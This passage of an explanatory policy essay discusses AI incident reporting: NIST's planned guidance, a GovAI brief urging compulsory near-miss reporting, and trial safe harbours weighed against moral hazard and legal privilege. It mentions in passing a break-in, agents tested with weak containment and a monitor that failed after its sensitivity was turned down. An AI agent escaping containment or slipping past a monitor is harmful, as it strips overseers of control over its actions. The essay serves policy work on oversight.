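| Frontier Model Forum | Member companies | Not directly |
| Federal guidance | Companies that train or test agents | No, because the tool did not exceed its instructions |

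NIST may eventually do more for cases like hers. MeriTalk reports that NIST plans to update its main guide to incident response and is considering a separate part on misuse, malfunctions and other unintended actions that cause harm. A secure tool can still give a doctor a dangerous answer. NIST has set no deadline for this work.

### Mandatory near-miss reporting and a trial safe harbour

All of these American routes are voluntary, so companies can ignore them when a report would be embarrassing. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, argues for making near-miss reports compulsory. It bases much of its case on the Hugging Face break-in, which California officials said fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI notified the EU authorities about the break-in, but EU rules do not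 require an independent investigation or make developers routinely share what they learn.

GovAI proposes extending reporting duties to near misses and to incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. Independent investigators would examine sufficiently serious cases, and the law would specify what data developers must keep. Developers would also have to plan repairs, and someone would check that they made them. This last proposal addresses a weakness in hospitals and some railways, which collected reports but changed little.

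Requiring all developers to report also reduces a disadvantage of being honest. If only one developer publishes its near misses, customers may conclude that its models are the most dangerous. When every developer publishes them, a long list is less damaging, and a suspiciously short one may attract attention.

Compulsory reporting of near misses is hard to enforce. An authority may learn from a victim's complaint that a company failed to report a break-in, but a near miss often leaves no victim to complain. In hospitals, compulsory reporting performed poorly even for events that had harmed patients. GovAI therefore also recommends testing safe harbours, which reduce or remove penalties for those who report candidly and early.

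Protection from lawsuits can matter more to a company than a waiver of fines. Suppose a hypothetical company has had a near miss. If it stays silent, there is a 5% chance that outsiders find out, at a cost of $100 million in fines and lawsuits, so the expected cost of silence is $5 million. The government then offers to waive all fines for companies that report, but anyone can use the report in court. If reporting creates a 20% chance of losing a $50 million lawsuit, its expected cost is $10 million, and the company stays silent. If nobody can use the report in court and the chance of losing drops to 5%, the expected cost of reporting falls to $2.5 million, and the company reports.

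### Should companies get the protection that pilots have?

Many people would object to offering AI companies immunity, as one reader did in a comment on Accascina's article. The reader also asked what SAFE could offer without it. Accascina replied that SAFE would at least provide a common record, which does not exist now.

There are good reasons to treat a company differently from a pilot. A pilot gains nothing by mishearing a controller and would probably die if the mistake caused a crash. A company that tests agents with weak containment saves time and money, while much of the danger falls on outsiders. The company also chooses how much to spend on preventing the next near miss, so moral hazard is a bigger problem than with pilots.

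This objection is strongest against a broad immunity. A trial could protect only reports of near misses that the authorities did not already know about, and only if the company fixed the cause by an agreed date. It could exclude cases where somebody was hurt, the company had ignored an earlier warning, or the same failure had happened before. Under those rules, a company that economised on containment could use the safe harbour for its first near miss but not for repeated ones. An employee who reported the problem internally would need separate protection, because the safe harbour would not stop the company from dismissing her.

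The other main objection is that the evidence an investigator needs would also help someone suing the company. The October guidance asks companies to preserve model weights, records of the model's reasoning and the actions that safeguards blocked. In the National Law Review article, a lawyer at Epstein Becker Green notes that the guidance does not deal with legal privilege, the rule that keeps some communications out of court. The lawyer expects the guidance's definitions to influence lawsuits, even though the practices are voluntary.

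The article advises companies to run investigations under a lawyer's direction where appropriate, so that they keep any legal privilege they have. This is sensible for a single company, but it could make reports much less useful to everyone else. For example, where an engineer might write "the monitor failed because we had turned down its sensitivity", a lawyer might prefer "the monitor did not perform as expected", from which another laboratory would learn almost nothing.

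A 2005 federal law partly solves this problem for American hospitals. It protects much of the material they prepare for patient safety organisations from use in lawsuits, but not original records such as a patient's chart. Staff can therefore speculate more freely about what went wrong, while an injured patient can still use the facts in the chart. An AI law could similarly protect a company's analysis of a near miss and leave its logs available to courts. This would work better for AI than for medicine in one respect, because logs often record an agent's actions in more detail than a chart records a doctor's. But the safe harbour would work only if companies had to keep the logs, so it depends on GovAI's proposal to specify what data they must preserve.

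With this protection, someone harmed by a later version of the agent would lose access to a document showing that the company had understood the danger. Lawmakers would have to decide whether the extra reports prevent enough harm to justify that loss, and nobody yet has the figures they would need. A trial could provide some. Independent auditors could search a random sample of logs at participating and non-participating companies, count the near misses and compare each company's total with the number it reported. Companies that volunteered might already be more open than the rest, so the auditors would need to begin counting before the protection took effect.
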